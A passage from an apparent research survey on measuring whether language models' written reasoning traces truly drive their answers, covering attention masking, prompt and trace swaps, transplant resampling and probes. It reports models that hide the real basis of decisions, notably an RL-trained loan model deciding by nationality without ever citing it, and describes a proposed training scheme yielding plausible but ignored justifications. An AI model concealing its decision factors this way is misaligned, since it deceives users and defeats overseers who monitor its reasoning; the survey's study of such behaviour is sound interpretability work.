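The test is modest because two models can be ordered in only two ways, so a measure with no merit would have an even chance of producing the right order. The models may also differ in other ways that affect the scores, such as the length of their traces. In addition, a model can need its trace without acknowledging the hint. It could follow a hint, work out a justification in its trace that doesn't mention the hint, and then base its answer on that justification. The trace would be necessary, but the judges would still mark it as unfaithful. The reversed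 order is therefore weaker evidence against KL-Nec as a measure of necessity than as a measure of honesty about hints.

### When the model is nearly certain

KL-DE has a different problem, which arises when a model gives almost all the probability to one answer. The KL divergence is then roughly minus the logarithm of the probability that the masked model gives to that same answer:

| Probability of the original answer under the mask | KL divergence (nats) |
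|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 |

In the last two rows, the mask overturns the answer equally decisively for practical purposes, yet one case counts twice as much as the other. A few such cases can dominate an average. The divergence can also understate an effect, as in the first row. The odds in favour of the answer may have fallen from 1,000,000:1 to 99:1, a large loss of support, but the divergence is only 0.01 because the answer was so secure to begin with.

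Jia and colleagues saw the problem in a model they had trained to repair faulty code. The model's KL-DE varied strongly with the uncertainty of the unmasked answer, but not in a consistent direction. Grad-DE varied much more smoothly, so they used the gradient measures as their main evidence and KL as a supplement.

The formulas help explain why. For a one-token answer with two options, let $p$ be the probability of the chosen answer and $d$ the logarithm of its odds. Then

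$$g_t = (1 - p)\left\lVert \frac{\partial d}{\partial \mathbf{e}_t} \right\rVert_2$$

As the model becomes certain, $1 - p$ shrinks and all the gradients shrink with it. Since this factor is the same for every token, it cancels when Jia and colleagues divide by the total.

Gradients measure only the effect of very small changes, so they can understate how much the answer depends on the trace. Suppose the answer copies the number 12 from the trace. Replacing the 12 with a 15 would change the answer completely, but the gradient is small if the model still treats a slightly changed embedding as a 12. The gradient can also be small when a trace states its result twice, because a small change to either copy may have no effect while the other is intact. Conversely, a gradient can be large for a change that no real word would produce, because words occupy only certain points in the continuous embedding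 space. Jia and colleagues describe their measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

### Blocking one sentence at a time

Masks can also hide a single step of the reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence of a trace at a time, in every layer and head, while leaving the text unchanged. At each later token, they measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the block, then averaged the logarithm of this divergence over each later sentence. Taking the logarithm keeps a few very large values from dominating the average. The result is a table of how strongly each sentence affects each later one.

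Blocking a sentence doesn't change the wording of later sentences, which the model wrote while it could still read the blocked one, so the method can miss some of that sentence's influence. Suppose sentence 5 works out that a box holds 12 eggs, sentence 9 repeats the number and sentence 20 uses it. With sentence 5 blocked, the model can still get the 12 from sentence 9, so the measured effect on sentence 20 may be small. Resampling the trace from sentence 5 onwards could change sentence 9 as well. Bogdan and colleagues therefore use suppression to look for direct links between sentences, while resampling measures the total effect.

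Bogdan and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The results were positively correlated in 19 of them, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. For sentences fewer than five apart, where indirect effects have less room to build up, it was 0.34. They regard this agreement as substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. It is good evidence that suppression detects some real dependence, but too weak to confirm any particular link.

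In their case study, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits of four bits each make 20, then decided in sentence 12 to check. Converting the number to decimal led it to a count of 19, and in sentence 43 it noticed the conflict. In sentence 66 it explained that leading zeros don't count. The suppression table had peaks from sentence 12 to sentences 43 and 66, and from sentence 43 to sentence 65, where the model returned to the conflict. Two more peaks linked the decimal value in sentence 32 to the sentences where the model decided to verify it and confirmed it. These links match a sensible reading of the trace, but this was one trace, chosen for illustration.

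### When information has more than one route

Blocking an attention path may have no effect because the model can get the same information through another path. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports a clear case in a model that reads both images and text. Information at one token, the shape token, reached a later colon token both directly and through the tokens in between. The model kept its correct answer in 99.7% of cases when the researchers blocked only the direct path, and in 90.6% when they blocked only the tokens in between from attending to the shape token. When they blocked all later tokens from attending to it, the figure fell to 25.3%. Either of the first two experiments alone would have suggested that the shape token hardly mattered.

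Written reasoning has the same kind of redundancy. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied three successive training versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as they added numbers. In column addition, a digit carried from one column has to appear in the next, so the experimenter knows which earlier step each later step needs. Dalton blocked attention to parts of the trace, let the model write the rest, and counted how often the relevant digit of a previously correct answer changed.

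Blocking the statement that applied a carry did little more damage than blocking a random statement. The preceding statement usually mentioned the carry too, so Dalton next blocked both. In the final version of the model, this changed the digit significantly more often than blocking a random pair. But it also disrupted other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the damage can't be due to the missing carry alone.

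Dalton also scored statements with the text held fixed, as Bogdan and colleagues had. Carry statements scored lower in the earliest version of the model than in the final version, yet blocking a pair disrupted newly written continuations about as much in both versions. This may be because small changes in probability that seem harmless along a fixed text build up when the model continues from its own altered words. A low score on a fixed trace therefore doesn't guarantee that the model could do without the statement.

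Researchers can deal with redundancy by blocking groups of tokens, or by leaving only one token open. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. The researchers blocked selected positions to test whether the model could do without them. They also let the answer token attend to only one of the reasoning positions, to test whether that position was enough.

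### The first word of the trace

In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a selective mask to follow the influence of a single token. In three distilled DeepSeek R1 models, traces that begin with "Okay" or "Alright" tend to be longer than those that begin with "First" or "To". The obvious explanation is that the first word changes the early text, which then changes the length. To test this, they changed the first token of existing traces, kept the next 199 tokens unchanged and let the model continue.

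The edit still shortened the traces. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K, traces that had begun with "Okay" or "Alright" ran for another 1,461 tokens on average. Replacing that first word with "To" reduced this to 419. Accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%, so the edit had not simply broken the model's reasoning.

Liu and colleagues then looked for the positions where the first token mattered. At each position $t$ they computed the model's next-token distribution twice, once with a first token typical of short traces and once with one typical of long traces, and measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

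$$J_t = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t^{\text{short}} \parallel m_t) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t^{\text{long}} \parallel m_t), \qquad m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_t^{\text{short}} + p_t^{\text{long}}\right)$$

This measure can't exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, unlike the KL divergence. The 10% of positions with the highest values accounted for roughly 69% to 82% of the total.

In the main experiment, they blocked attention to the first token only at positions where $J_t$ exceeded a threshold. On two sets of mathematics problems, this reduced the difference in length between traces beginning with "First" and those beginning with "Okay" by 51% to 96%. As a control, they blocked the same attention at every third position, regardless of $J_t$. The threshold selected only 0.6% to 23% of positions, but blocking at those positions reduced the difference more than the control did in every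 model on both sets.

On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, blocking every third position worked better than the selective mask in two of the three models. Liu and colleagues point out that the first token already had less effect on length in these tasks, and that their thresholds selected fewer positions.

This is good evidence that later tokens keep attending to the first one, at least in these closely related models. But the evidence is about the length of the trace, which can become much shorter without changing the answer. Some of the gap also remained. Positions below the threshold could still attend to the first token, and activations elsewhere in the trace may have passed on its influence.

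### Whether a masked model is still the same model

The main objection to all these experiments is that the model was never trained with such a mask. Bogdan and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. If the answer changes, the model may have needed the hidden text, or the mask may have disrupted it by creating an unfamiliar internal state. For example, *KisMATH* (2025) reports that blocking attention to the steps on a reasoning path made models significantly less certain of their answers to GSM8K problems. Losing the content of those steps would have that effect, but so might general disruption.

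Masking the whole prompt can disrupt the model because the first token is often an attention sink, and hiding it shifts its attention weight onto other tokens. If a head gives the first token 0.50 of its weight, hiding that token alone doubles the weight on everything else. When the first token is a standard marker that opens every text, the experimenter can leave it visible without revealing anything about the prompt, because the marker can attend only to itself.

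The concern applies to most experiments that alter a model's internals. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions often push activations outside the range the model normally produces. Some of these shifts are harmless because they do not affect the rest of the network. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that others activate hidden pathways, which produce the expected result by a mechanism the model does not normally use.

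Such a pathway could make a masking experiment misleading even if accuracy stays high. Suppose a model normally takes a number from the question, and its trace happens to repeat that number. When a mask hides the question, the attention heads that normally read the number there may read the copy in the trace instead. The answer stays the same, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model had been relying on its trace. The small changes in accuracy that Wang and colleagues found could be explained this way.

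The simplest control is to mask a similar number of random tokens, as Dalton did with random statements and pairs. If the random mask does as much damage, the damage is little evidence that the chosen text matters in particular. The comparison is fairest when the random tokens are also about as far from the answer as the chosen ones and usually receive about as much attention, because masking tokens that received little attention hardly affects the model.

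A more specific prediction also helps distinguish the loss of a particular influence from general disruption, which might push all the results the same way, for example by making every trace shorter. In the first-token study, the mask shortened traces that began with "Okay", lengthened those that began with "First", or did both, depending on the model and the problems. That pattern fits the loss of a particular influence better.

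Researchers can also repeat the test without a mask. Bogdan and colleagues compared suppression with resampling, which gives the model only text it wrote itself. Liu and colleagues left attention intact and, at the sensitive positions, drew the next token from the probabilities the model would have produced if the trace had begun with the other first token. Using the probabilities for "Okay" in traces that began with "First" made them 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, and the reverse substitution shortened traces by 53% to 90%. Tests with and without a mask have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than more masked runs would be.

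Training a model with the mask in place would make the mask part of its training conditions, but the resulting model might use its trace differently from the original.

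## Swapping prompts and reasoning traces

A swap test changes only the text the model reads and leaves its attention intact. The experimenter follows one prompt with the reasoning the model wrote for another, then checks whether the answer agrees with the prompt or the inserted reasoning. The experimenter must be able to insert text into the model's reasoning and have the model continue from there, but doesn't need access to its activations.

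### The two-by-two table

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one fact, such as a loan applicant's nationality.
2. Run the model on each prompt and save both traces.
3. Combine each prompt with each trace, which gives four inputs.
4. End the trace with the marker that normally closes the reasoning, so that the model has to answer at once.
5. Record how often, or with what probability, the model gives a particular answer.

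The invented approval rates below are for a Canadian applicant (prompt 1) and an otherwise identical American one (prompt 2).

| | Trace 1 | Trace 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.84 | 0.01 |

The two rows would be the same if the answer depended only on the trace, and the two columns would be the same if it depended only on the prompt. Here the answer depends on both, and the total effect of nationality is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

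The trace's share of that total depends on the order of the changes. Changing the prompt first lowers approval from 0.99 to 0.84, and changing the trace then lowers it from 0.84 to 0.01. Changing the trace first lowers approval from 0.99 to 0.40, and the prompt accounts for the rest. The two mediated shares are

$$\frac{0.84 - 0.01}{0.98} \approx 85\%, \qquad \frac{0.99 - 0.40}{0.98} \approx 60\%$$

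As in the earlier table about a hint, the shares differ because the prompt and the trace interact. There the two strengthened each other, but here each partly compensates for the other. Switching to the American prompt lowers approval by 0.15 when the trace favours approval and by 0.39 when it doesn't.

Part of the interaction comes from using probabilities, which can't exceed 1. When the trace has already made approval likely, the prompt can't raise it much further. Log odds have no such limit. After converting the four numbers to log odds, the trace's share is 68% if the prompt changes first and 54% if the trace changes first, a smaller gap than with probabilities.

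*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which analyses sequences of actions by AI agents, uses the convention that gives 85% here, in which the mediated effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. An earlier version reported that the two effects added up to the total to within about $6 \times 10^{-17}$. The later version drops this figure because it measured only rounding error, and instead compares each estimate with a value calculated by hand.

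### The loan experiment

*Do models say what they learn?* applies a swap test to a model that had learned to decide loan applications by nationality alone. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Each prompt gave the age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses of an applicant for a $5,000 loan. The model reasoned in writing, then recommended approving or rejecting the loan. It earned up to 2 points for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans, and up to 1 point for giving a valid recommendation in the required format. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

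The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applicants, its recommendations followed nationality about 99.5% of the time. Nationality appeared in 43.9% of its responses, mostly in restatements of the applicant's details, but never as a reason for the recommendation.

Even so, the reasoning changed with the applicant's nationality. One applicant was a 65-year-old administrator who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. When the prompt described him as Canadian, the model called the deficit a minor concern. When it described him as American, the model wrote that the deficit could indicate financial strain and that the risk of default was relatively high.

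The researchers took 1,200 cases in which the trace never mentioned nationality. They changed "Canadian" to "American" in the prompt, or vice versa, and kept the original trace word for word. The model then made a new recommendation at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same. The researchers conclude that nationality affected the recommendation mostly through the reasoning, with a smaller direct effect from the prompt.

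For each applicant, this experiment fills two cells of the table. One pairs the original prompt with its own trace, and the other pairs the changed prompt with that same trace. The experiment never uses the trace the model would have written for the changed prompt. The crossed cell is prompt 2 with trace 1 for a Canadian applicant, and prompt 1 with trace 2 for an American. The 85% combines Canadian and American applicants, so it does not give the value of either crossed cell.

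Two invented examples show what this combined figure can hide. Both assume equal numbers of Canadians and Americans, and approval rates of 0.99 and 0.01 when the prompt and trace match.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, American prompt with Canadian trace | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Approval, Canadian prompt with American trace | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Recommendations that stay the same | 85% | 85% |
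| Trace's share if the prompt changes first | 86% | 100% |
| Trace's share if the trace changes first | 86% | 71% |

The prompt and trace do not interact in example A. In example B, the prompt has no effect after a favourable trace and a considerable effect after an unfavourable one. Reporting the two directions separately would distinguish these cases.

The researchers also ran two follow-ups in response to a reader's suggestion. In the first, they left out the marker that closes the reasoning, so the model could add to the old trace before making its recommendation. The share of unchanged recommendations fell from 85% to 75%. In one case, the old trace ended with a warning about the applicant's precarious finances. The model added that the applicant's income was relatively high and changed its recommendation from reject to accept.

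In the second follow-up, they deleted the second half of each trace, keeping about 150 of 300 tokens, and let the model write the rest. Only about 37% of recommendations stayed the same. The changed prompt could now also influence the answer through the newly written half, so this drop doesn't mean that the direct effect grew. If the model had written a completely new trace, it would have kept almost none of its old recommendations, because it follows nationality 99.5% of the time. The first half of the trace must therefore already have had considerable influence.

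The last lines of a trace may account for much of the 85%, since many traces end with a judgment about whether the applicant is likely to repay.

### Moving a trace piece by piece

Researchers can find where a trace's influence builds up by moving successively longer parts of it to another prompt. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call this transplant resampling in *Thought Branches*. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They ran each version 100 times and kept 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose one trace that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

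They then cut each hinted trace after every sentence in turn, placed the opening part after the question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. Longer openings made the hinted answer more common, usually gradually and without a jump at any one sentence. The word "Wait", which often comes before the model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often in traces written with the hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many small decisions about what to recall and when to backtrack.

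In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used the same method to compare two kinds of misleading sentence. One made a false clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and the other simply asserted that the option was correct. For each kind, they selected 20 traces from the same model that ended in the wrong option without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each trace every four sentences and sampled 30 answers at each cut.

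The probability of the wrong answer typically reached 0.5 about 35% of the way through the trace after a false clinical claim, and 72% of the way through after a bare assertion. When this probability was averaged over the length of each trace, the median was 0.56 for false claims and 0.24 for bare assertions. The false claim apparently enters the reasoning early, whereas the assertion has most of its effect near the conclusion. But Linzmayer and Elhadad had no matching traces from prompts without a misleading sentence, so part of the late rise may occur because models often settle on an answer late anyway.

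Both studies selected traces that ended in the wrong answer, including some that might have reached it without the hint. Suppose a model gives that answer 10% of the time without a hint and 30% with one. About a third of the selected traces might then have reached it anyway, and moving those traces to another prompt would also make the wrong answer more likely. The rising curves are good evidence that the words of the trace influence the answer, but they don't show how much of that influence came from the hint.

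### Results by model and task

Paul and colleagues had already crossed questions and reasoning for a wider range of models. For StrategyQA and a set of questions about causation, they had GPT-4 rewrite each question to change its answer, then removed poor rewrites by hand. For the mathematics problems in GSM8K, they replaced the numbers automatically. As in the Poseidon example, the indirect effect is the accuracy lost when only the reasoning changes, and the direct effect is the accuracy lost when only the question changes. Neither effect uses the fourth cell of the two-by-two table, the altered question with its own reasoning, which is needed to measure the interaction.

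The table gives a selection of the results in percentage points of accuracy, with the indirect effect first and the direct effect second.

| Model | Source of traces | StrategyQA | GSM8K | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | itself | 40.0 / 22.2 | 21.0 / 30.0 | 29.1 / 48.0 |
| ChatGPT | itself | 15.3 / 9.1 | 56.3 / 1.0 | 21.1 / 27.4 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 2.6 / 13.6 | 57.8 / 16.6 | 4.6 / 10.8 |
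| GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | 26.1 / 27.3 | 62.6 / 14.7 | 8.5 / 10.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | GPT-4 | 24.5 / 25.0 | 27.5 / 8.5 | 2.3 / 1.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4 | 8.4 / 30.5 | 1.4 / 36.7 | −2.3 / 8.6 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | GPT-4 | 26.6 / 30.6 | 57.2 / 5.2 | 8.0 / 5.1 |
| Flan-T5-11B | GPT-4 | 36.9 / 35.7 | 31.2 / 12.2 | 7.4 / 13.1 |

The effects depend heavily on the task. With traces from GPT-4, the indirect effect on GSM8K was larger than the direct effect for every model except LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. On StrategyQA, the two were often similar. The effects on the causation questions were small, which Paul and colleagues attribute partly to the smaller models' near-random performance. When a model is mostly guessing, changing the question or the reasoning can't lower its accuracy much.

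The source of the trace also matters. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's indirect effect was larger than its direct effect when it was given its own traces, but smaller when it was given GPT-4's. Results from testing a model on another model's reasoning may therefore not apply to how it uses its own.

Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may weaken a model's reliance on its reasoning, because ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat had larger direct than indirect effects. The evidence is mixed. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat had a larger direct effect on all three tasks, but ChatGPT did not on GSM8K. Stable Vicuna-13B, also trained on human ratings, had an indirect effect of 45.1 points on GSM8K and a direct effect of 2.4 points.

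A low indirect effect can also mean that the model corrected the reasoning. When GPT-4 received altered steps for a mathematics problem, it often identified them as wrong and then wrote correct ones. The added sentences in the loan experiment similarly changed some recommendations. Forcing an immediate answer prevents such corrections, so tests with and without that restriction measure different things.

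Models also differed on individual questions. One question was whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA, and the altered reasoning included the claims that the party was registered there and that people living in England could vote. GPT-4 and ChatGPT still answered no, while LLaMA-3-70B followed the reasoning and answered yes. On a question about how far an albatross can fly without rest, GPT-4 and ChatGPT followed the altered reasoning and LLaMA-3-70B didn't.

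The indirect effect on GSM8K tended to fall as problems required more steps. For ChatGPT, it fell from 65.6 points on two-step problems to 21 on six-step problems, though it was higher at four steps than at three. Paul and colleagues take this as a sign that models follow longer reasoning less reliably. Lower accuracy on long problems could also contribute, because changing the reasoning can't reduce accuracy on problems the model already gets wrong.

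Training can increase the indirect effect. Paul and colleagues trained a small model, T5-3B, to give different answers after correct and altered reasoning. On StrategyQA, the model's indirect effect was 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 after ordinary training on reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava found that the balance between a hint's direct effect on the answer and its indirect effect through the reasoning also depends on how the prompt presents the hint. They used traces that did not mention the hint and measured the probability of the hinted answer. The direct effect was usually larger when the prompt stated the answer in its metadata. The indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the correct options in worked examples and the suggested option in the question. They suggest that a model can use an explicit answer directly, whereas a subtle pattern affects the answer more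 through the reasoning.

In Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative on both question sets tested. Moving the trace written with the hint to the prompt without the hint made the hinted answer less likely. A mediated share makes little sense here. If the direct effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect is −0.10, the total is 0.40, and the direct effect is 125% of the total. Reporting the two effects separately avoids this problem.

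### Traces from unrelated questions

Another kind of swap replaces the trace with one from a completely different question. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) examines why the wording of models' reasoning becomes strange during training. Sullivan and Koller trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on GSM8K, some by reinforcement learning on correct answers and others on example solutions. They used the swap to check whether the models used the words of their traces or only the extra computation that comes with processing more tokens.

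For each trained model, they collected 128 questions with the model's traces and answers and sorted the traces into ten groups by length. They then kept each question but replaced its trace with five others from the same group, one at a time. For question $x_i$ with trace $z_i$ and answer $y_i$, the score for a replacement trace $z_k$ is

$$\Delta = \pi(y_i \mid x_i, z_i) - \pi(y_i \mid x_i, z_k)$$

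where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. If any trace of about that length worked equally well, the average would be near zero.

The average drop in the probability of the original answer was above zero for every trained model. In one set of reinforcement-learning runs, the probability fell by 0.90 for Qwen, 0.69 for Llama and 0.34 for Gemma. The smallest drop that Sullivan and Koller report is about 0.05, for a Gemma model trained on example solutions. That drop was statistically significant but too small to suggest much reliance on the written reasoning. The size of a drop also depends on the starting probability, since a probability that starts at 0.40 can't fall by more than 0.40.

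The large drops show that the trace contributes more than its length. The lengths need to match because a much shorter replacement could lower the probability just by giving the model fewer tokens to compute with. But the drops combine two effects, because an unrelated trace removes the working for the original question and usually also states a result for another one. If a question about sheep comes with a trace that ends in 70 dollars, the model may answer 70. The probability of the original answer would then fall even if the model could have solved the sheep problem without its trace. Removing the final results from the replacement traces would help separate the two effects.

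A swap between prompts that differ in one fact shows whether that fact affects the answer directly from the prompt, through the reasoning, or both. A swap with an unrelated trace keeps the prompt fixed and tests whether the answer depends on the words of the trace at all, but it can't measure the direct effect of any particular fact.

A model can therefore depend heavily on its trace in one test and hardly at all in the other. Suppose the trace again narrows four options to two, but the model then picks the one a hint in the prompt favours. An unrelated trace would sharply lower the probability of that answer, because the model would lose its shortlist. But if the model writes the same shortlist with or without the hint, the hint's whole effect is direct. The opposite can happen when a model ignores a trace that obviously belongs to another question and solves the problem afresh. The unrelated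 trace then makes little difference, but the same model might follow a trace about an applicant who differs only in nationality.

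## What a swap result does and does not prove

In the loan study, 85% of recommendations stayed the same after the swap. The researchers took this as evidence that nationality affected the recommendations mostly through the reasoning. Several commenters on the post questioned that conclusion, and later studies are relevant to their objections.

### A decision made before the reasoning

One commenter on *Do models say what they learn?*, whose suggestion led to the follow-up tests, thinks the model decides as soon as it reads the nationality and then writes a justification. In this account, the model finds the justification easier to use than the prompt when it makes its recommendation, because it is hard for attention to pick out one word from a long text. The trace then works as a cache of a decision the model has already made. The commenter guesses that the cached signal could be as crude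 as a count of words like "precarious" and "deficit".

On this reading, the recommendation depends on the trace only while the trace remains a reliable copy. The commenter expects the dependence to fade with longer training, more noise or more varied tasks, because a model that attends only to the nationality can't be misled by a badly written justification. The practical worry is that researchers will assume larger models also depend on their traces, and will wrongly rule out hidden reasoning when swapping those traces doesn't change behaviour.

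Arditi, who designed and ran the loan experiments, agreed with the description of the trace as a cache but was unsure why this made the mediation weak. The aim was to study what a model learns in this setting without special pressure. The model did not learn to ignore its traces, though it could have.

The prediction about longer training seems doubtful if nothing else changes. The trained model already followed nationality almost perfectly, so it earned almost the same reward whether it relied on the trace or on the nationality itself. Further training on the same task would have little to correct. Noise in the trace would give training more to correct, because a model that relies on its trace loses reward whenever the trace gets the nationality wrong.

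The commenter proposed creating that pressure by starting two runs that differ only in nationality, letting each reason for a random length, swapping the partial traces, and letting both continue. Each run's reward would still depend on the nationality in its own prompt. A model trained this way should learn to stop relying on any reasoning from before the swap that conflicts with its prompt, and eventually to ignore the trace while still writing plausible justifications. Arditi thought the idea would suit someone who wanted a model to ignore its reasoning. Neither reports having run it. Training can also make a model's answer depend more on its reasoning, as it did when Paul and colleagues trained T5-3B.

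A simpler test is to make the trained model recommend without reasoning. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* predicts that its recommendations would be similar, because the model may have learned by the end of training to get the answer in a single pass. Arditi ran this experiment for that post, which presents it as a demonstration of reasoning that a model still writes but no longer needs. But a model that doesn't need its trace may still follow it when there is one, and the 85% suggests that this one does.

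### Traces that state their conclusion

Another commenter argued that the recommendation should almost never change when the frozen trace ends with a verdict on the applicant. If all the loan traces ended this way, 85% would be surprisingly low. A third commenter had frozen the whole trace in toy examples, found no direct effect, and suggested testing smaller parts of it.

Swapping the whole trace can show complete mediation even when a single sentence in it produces the whole effect. A model could write several lines of reasoning that make no difference, add a verdict based directly on the nationality in the prompt, and then copy that verdict into its recommendation.

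In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) measured how strongly models follow a stated conclusion. Garcia's hypothesis, called answer-text readout dominance, is that a model given a finished trace takes its answer mainly from any explicit answer in the text. The traces were worked solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems that ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia combined correct or corrupted steps with a right or wrong answer line and recorded how often the model answered correctly.

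| Model | Steps | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Corrupted | 95% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | Corrupted | 99% | 5% |

The answer line matters more than the steps, but the steps matter too. Corrupting the steps lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's score by 5 points when the answer line was right and by 38 points when it was wrong.

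The answer line can also mislead researchers about which part of a trace most affects the model's answer. Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. After Garcia removed the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, and corrupting the middle third lowered it by 6.

The model could use the steps. In another test, Qwen 2.5-3B solved 58% of problems from the steps without an answer line, compared with 6% from the question alone. When Garcia added a strongly worded wrong answer line, the model gave that answer 87% of the time.

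How often a model follows a wrong answer in the trace or prompt depends on both the answer's position and the model's size. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it was the last line of the trace, but only 2% of the time when it appeared in a header before the question. On the same type of solution, Qwen 2.5-14B followed the wrong last line 6% of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B 1%. The decline is less steep in some other models. Qwen3-14B, for example, still followed it 48% of the time.

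The loan model was a version of Qwen 2.5-7B, so it is in the size range where this copying is strong. But Garcia's main results apply only to traces that end in an explicit answer line, and a loan verdict is usually less explicit, so the percentages can't be applied to the loan experiment.

Removing the conclusion from a trace before swapping it can itself change the model's answers. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a neutral sentence, Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 61% to 27%, even though all the steps were intact. When the replacement sentence instead announced a check of the calculation, the model reversed the sign of 94 out of 100 answers. Researchers therefore need to test the edited trace with its original prompt as well, to separate the effect of the edit from that of the swap.

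### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

If the model decides before it reasons, its activations at the end of the prompt should already contain the decision. Researchers look for it using probes, small classifiers trained to predict the decision from those activations.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each model and task, they took the activations at the last token before the reasoning and averaged them separately over questions that the model went on to answer yes and no. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

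$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

A new question scores high if its activations point in a similar direction to $w$. Cox and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen yes question scores higher than a randomly chosen no question. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

The AUC was at least 0.98 for every model on questions about anachronisms and social conduct, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on questions about whether a sentence about sport was plausible. On logical deduction it was only 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%, but it hardly changed that model's accuracy on anachronisms.

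A probe can predict an answer from information the model doesn't use. Cox and colleagues therefore added multiples of $w$ to the activations while the models reasoned and answered. This changed answers more often than adding random vectors of the same length at right angles to $w$. Sometimes the reasoning included false claims that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other times the stated facts were true, but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

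These results are good evidence that the direction $w$ affects the answer. They are weaker evidence that the state at the end of the prompt determines it, because Cox and colleagues also changed the activations at every later token, including the answer tokens. The invented facts show that steering the model towards an answer can change its reasoning, so an early decision could still affect the answer through the written reasoning.

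*Reasoning Theater*, a paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, tracked the answer through the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers compared three predictions at successive points: one from a probe, one from the model itself when forced to answer immediately, and one from another language model that read only the text so far. On the easier recall questions in MMLU, a set of exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were well above chance from the start, while the predictions from the text alone lagged behind. On the harder science questions in GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved together.

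When DeepSeek-R1 stopped early, as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, it used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it used 33% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion with arithmetic. In a typical problem, A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and the model has to find A. They trained a separate probe for each variable at every token and layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes on tokens before the reasoning identified A 18% of the time and B about half the time. The best probes on tokens within the reasoning identified each variable at least 97% of the time. Eight other models showed the same pattern. Replacing activations within the reasoning also affected the final answer much more than replacing them within the problem.

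Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions the studies used. Kudo and colleagues point out that a model can answer many of the questions on which Cox and colleagues' probes did well from knowledge or common sense, and that those probes struggled on logical deduction, the task most like arithmetic. Goodfire's contrast between recall and science questions fits this explanation.

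Probe accuracy also depends on the type of probe. On MMLU, Goodfire's probes averaged 88% accuracy when they combined activations from many tokens, but linear probes on single tokens never exceeded 32%, where guessing gives 25%. Kudo and colleagues used linear probes on single tokens, so low accuracy before the reasoning doesn't rule out an answer stored in a form these probes can't read. Garcia's results make such a stored answer less likely for mathematics. When Qwen 2.5-3B had to answer after its first reasoning step, it was right 2% of the time, compared with 56% after the complete trace.

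The loan rule needs only one fact from the prompt, so it resembles the questions that models decide early. A probe might well find the decision before the written reasoning starts, although the loan post doesn't report one. That result would support the commenter's account of where the decision comes from, but the recommendation could still depend on the written reasoning.

### Combinations the model never meets

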